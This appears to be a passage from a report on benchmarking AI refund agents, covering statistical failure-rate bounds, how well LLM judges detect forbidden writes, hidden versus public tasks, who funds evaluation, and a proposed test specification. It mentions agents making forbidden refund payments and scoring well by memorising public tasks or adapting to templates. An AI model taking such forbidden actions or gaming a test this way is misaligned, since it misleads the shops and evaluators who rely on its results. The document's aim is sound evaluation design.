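GPT-4.1 mini, given the full transcripts but no policy, caught 1 of the 11 forbidden writes in Im's labelled sample. If *s* is 1/11, 300 episodes that it passes give a bound of 11%. GPT-5.6 Sol, also without the policy, caught 5 of the 11, so with *s* at 5/11 the bound from 300 passed episodes would be 2.2%. If a judge catches none of the forbidden writes, its passes can't establish a bound, regardless of the number of episodes.

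| Failure rate to rule out | Clean episodes if the grader catches every failure | If it catches half | If it catches 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 120 | 660 |
| 1% | 300 | 600 | 3,300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 33,000 |

Running more episodes could make up for a weak judge, but only if the evaluator knows the judge's detection rate, *s*. Eleven forbidden writes are too few to establish it. If a judge caught one of them, its true detection rate might, at the same 95% confidence, be as low as 0.5%. At that rate, even 300 clean episodes would show nothing. The formula also assumes that the judge is equally likely to miss any failure. If it always misses a certain kind, such as refunds on items past the return deadline, more episodes won't reveal those failures.

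Evaluators can measure *s* by giving the grader episodes in which they have planted a failure. The same rule then applies to the grader's misses: if it catches all of *m* planted failures, it misses at most about 3/*m* of failures like them. Sixty planted failures are enough to show that it misses no more than 5%. With *s* at 0.95, the bound after 300 clean episodes rises only from 1% to 1.05%. (Since each of the two bounds could be wrong 5% of the time, the combined claim has a confidence of at least 90%.)

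Planting failures takes much less work than having people check 300 passed episodes, but it tests only for failures that someone has thought of. A random sample of passed episodes can also reveal unexpected ones. An evaluator who wants to support a claim of a low failure rate therefore needs both.

A grader that rejects everything would catch every planted failure, so false fails matter too. With the policy in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 40 of 55 good episodes. At that rate, if an agent handled 300 requests perfectly, the grader would still raise about 218 false alarms for people to clear.

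### Open tasks and hidden tasks

Outsiders found many of the faults in τ-bench and SWE-bench because they could read the tasks and the answer keys. But developers can train on public tasks, sometimes without meaning to, and their agents may then score well from memory. Hiding the tasks helps prevent this but also keeps outsiders from finding wrong answer keys.

The International Network's guidance recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. The US government has begun to run independent evaluations on data that developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, reports that the first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not include customer-service agents.

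Hidden tasks do not stay hidden indefinitely, because to test a proprietary agent, the evaluator usually has to send each customer request to the company's servers. A contract can forbid the company to keep the requests or train on them, but the evaluator can't easily verify that the company complies.

McGregor and colleagues propose different degrees of secrecy. The developer of an airline agent might know which jobs the test covers, such as rebooking, but not the individual requests. For an agent sold as general-purpose, MLCommons might also hide the area, so the developer would not know whether the test covered flights or hotel rooms. They argue that greater secrecy makes the measurement more general. This works only if the hidden areas represent the whole range of the agent's uses, because success on a secret hotel test is still weak evidence that the agent can handle plumbers' appointments.

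Evaluators can also replace the tasks periodically or have a program generate them. Each approach has a different weakness:

| Approach | What outsiders can check | How it loses value | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Scores only, unless an auditor gets access | Tasks leak as companies' agents attempt them | Security and audits |
| Periodic renewal | Old tasks, once the evaluator retires and publishes them | Scores from different editions may not be comparable | Writing new tasks |
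| Generated tasks | The generator's code and rules | Agents learn the templates | Building and checking the generator |

When a benchmark is renewed periodically, outsiders discover errors in the answer key only after people have used the scores. Evaluators can compare editions more easily if they run some of the same agents on both, provided those agents are still available.

Generated tasks suit refunds because a program can apply the policy to each invented purchase and compute the right answer. The generator can be wrong, as it was in the benchmark Gurram re-scored, but outsiders can read its code and report the mistake, which they can't do with a private test set.

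Evaluators could combine these approaches by publishing the generator but drawing the random numbers that select the tasks only after the developer has submitted the agent. Outsiders could then check the rules without developers being able to prepare for particular requests. Training on the generator would be legitimate if it taught the agent to apply the whole policy. The customers' wording needs more protection, because agents can adapt to a few templates. People could write this wording, keep it private and replace it regularly.

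Evaluators could publish a cryptographic hash of the benchmark's private files before testing. A hash is a short code computed from the files, and it would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. When the evaluators later release the tasks, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that they are the original ones.

### Who pays and who is independent

The organisations with the strongest reason to pay for a benchmark often sell the agents it tests. The contributors MLCommons announced for its agent standard include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, as well as universities and testing companies. The chair of the working group behind the ladder works at Google. Excluding companies that sell agents would mean losing what they know about how agents fail in use. But they also benefit from easy tasks and from knowing the test in advance.

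A testing company that depends on fees from developers has a similar conflict of interest, since developers may prefer a lenient tester. Buyers have a better incentive because they are harmed when an agent fails. NIST lists an agreement under which its AI centre will support evaluation in US federal procurement, a step towards testing for buyers. However, a small shop can't afford much testing alone, and each shop would rather another paid for it.

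A shared fund could solve part of the problem. Developers and buyers would both contribute, but developers would have no access to the hidden tasks and no power to delay or withhold the results. Public funding would also reduce dependence on developers, although a government has its own priorities and may be a customer of the same companies. In either case, the evaluator should disclose who paid and let an outside auditor inspect the hidden answer keys.

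### A specification for a refund agent

A refund agent is a good candidate for such a benchmark because most refund decisions follow from records such as the purchase date, the price and any earlier refund. Suppose a shop wants evidence that two failure rates are below 1%: how often the agent pays a refund that the policy forbids, and how often it refuses a legitimate refund or pays the wrong amount.

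A public program would generate 800 distinct forbidden requests and 800 distinct legitimate ones. An agent could fail up to three of each kind and still support a claim that its failure rate for that kind is below 1%. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.25% would meet this standard about 86% of the time for each kind, compared with 47% if it had to complete 300 episodes without a failure. To measure pass^8, the agent would attempt 100 of the tasks seven more times. It would also attempt those 100 once with failing tools, once with reformatted data and once with reworded requests. The total of 2,600 episodes would cost at most about $5,200 at the average price on Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard.

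Two people should separately translate the policy into code, because a mistake in the code could make hundreds of answers wrong. If their programs give different results for a request, either one program is wrong or the policy is unclear, and the shop can settle the question before testing begins.

Ordinary code would then check that:

- the final database matches the expected one, including records that the agent had no reason to change;
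- the money went to the right customer and payment method, in the right amount;
- the agent verified the customer's identity and looked up the purchase before paying;
- the customer confirmed the refund by pressing a button, which leaves a record in the log;
- the amount in the agent's message matches the amount it paid.

The evaluator would test this code on at least 60 planted failures for each of the two failure rates. Two people would also read 300 randomly chosen episodes without knowing the code's verdicts. They would look for misleading explanations, unexpected harm, wrong answer keys and simulated customers who failed to follow their instructions. At 20 minutes per episode and $50 an hour for each reader, this would cost $10,000. Labelling all 2,600 episodes this way would cost about $87,000.

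An LLM judge could flag suspicious episodes for people to read in addition to the random sample, and help estimate averages, such as how often the agent's explanations are clear, using the human labels to correct its bias. It could not overrule the code or approve a refund decision. An open-weight judge is preferable because others can then repeat its judgments.

The published results would include:

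- the number of tasks, runs and failures for each kind of request, with the upper bounds;
- pass^8 and the success rate under each altered condition;
- the planted failures that the code missed, and every verdict on which people and code disagreed;
- the typical and the largest loss from a failure;
- the versions of the agent, simulated customer and policy, with the dates of the runs;
- who paid, and the results of all earlier attempts by the same developer.

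The evaluator cannot decide for the shop whether a failure rate of 1% is acceptable. If 2,000 customers a month ask for refunds that the policy forbids, a 1% rate means about 20 wrongful refunds a month. If the agent cannot refund more than $100 without approval, the expected loss is at most $2,000 a month, which the shop can compare with the cost of having staff handle the requests. A bank whose agent could transfer $100,000 would need a much lower failure rate, and a much larger test to verify it.

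The shop's policy and customers will also differ from those in the benchmark. McGregor and colleagues expect buyers to use product benchmarks to choose a few candidates, then test those themselves. NIST is developing guidance for that testing. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations. The shop could begin by letting the refund agent propose refunds while employees make the decisions independently. If the agent received 300 different forbidden requests and never proposed paying, the shop would have the same 1% bound for its own customers, provided that the employees' decisions were right.
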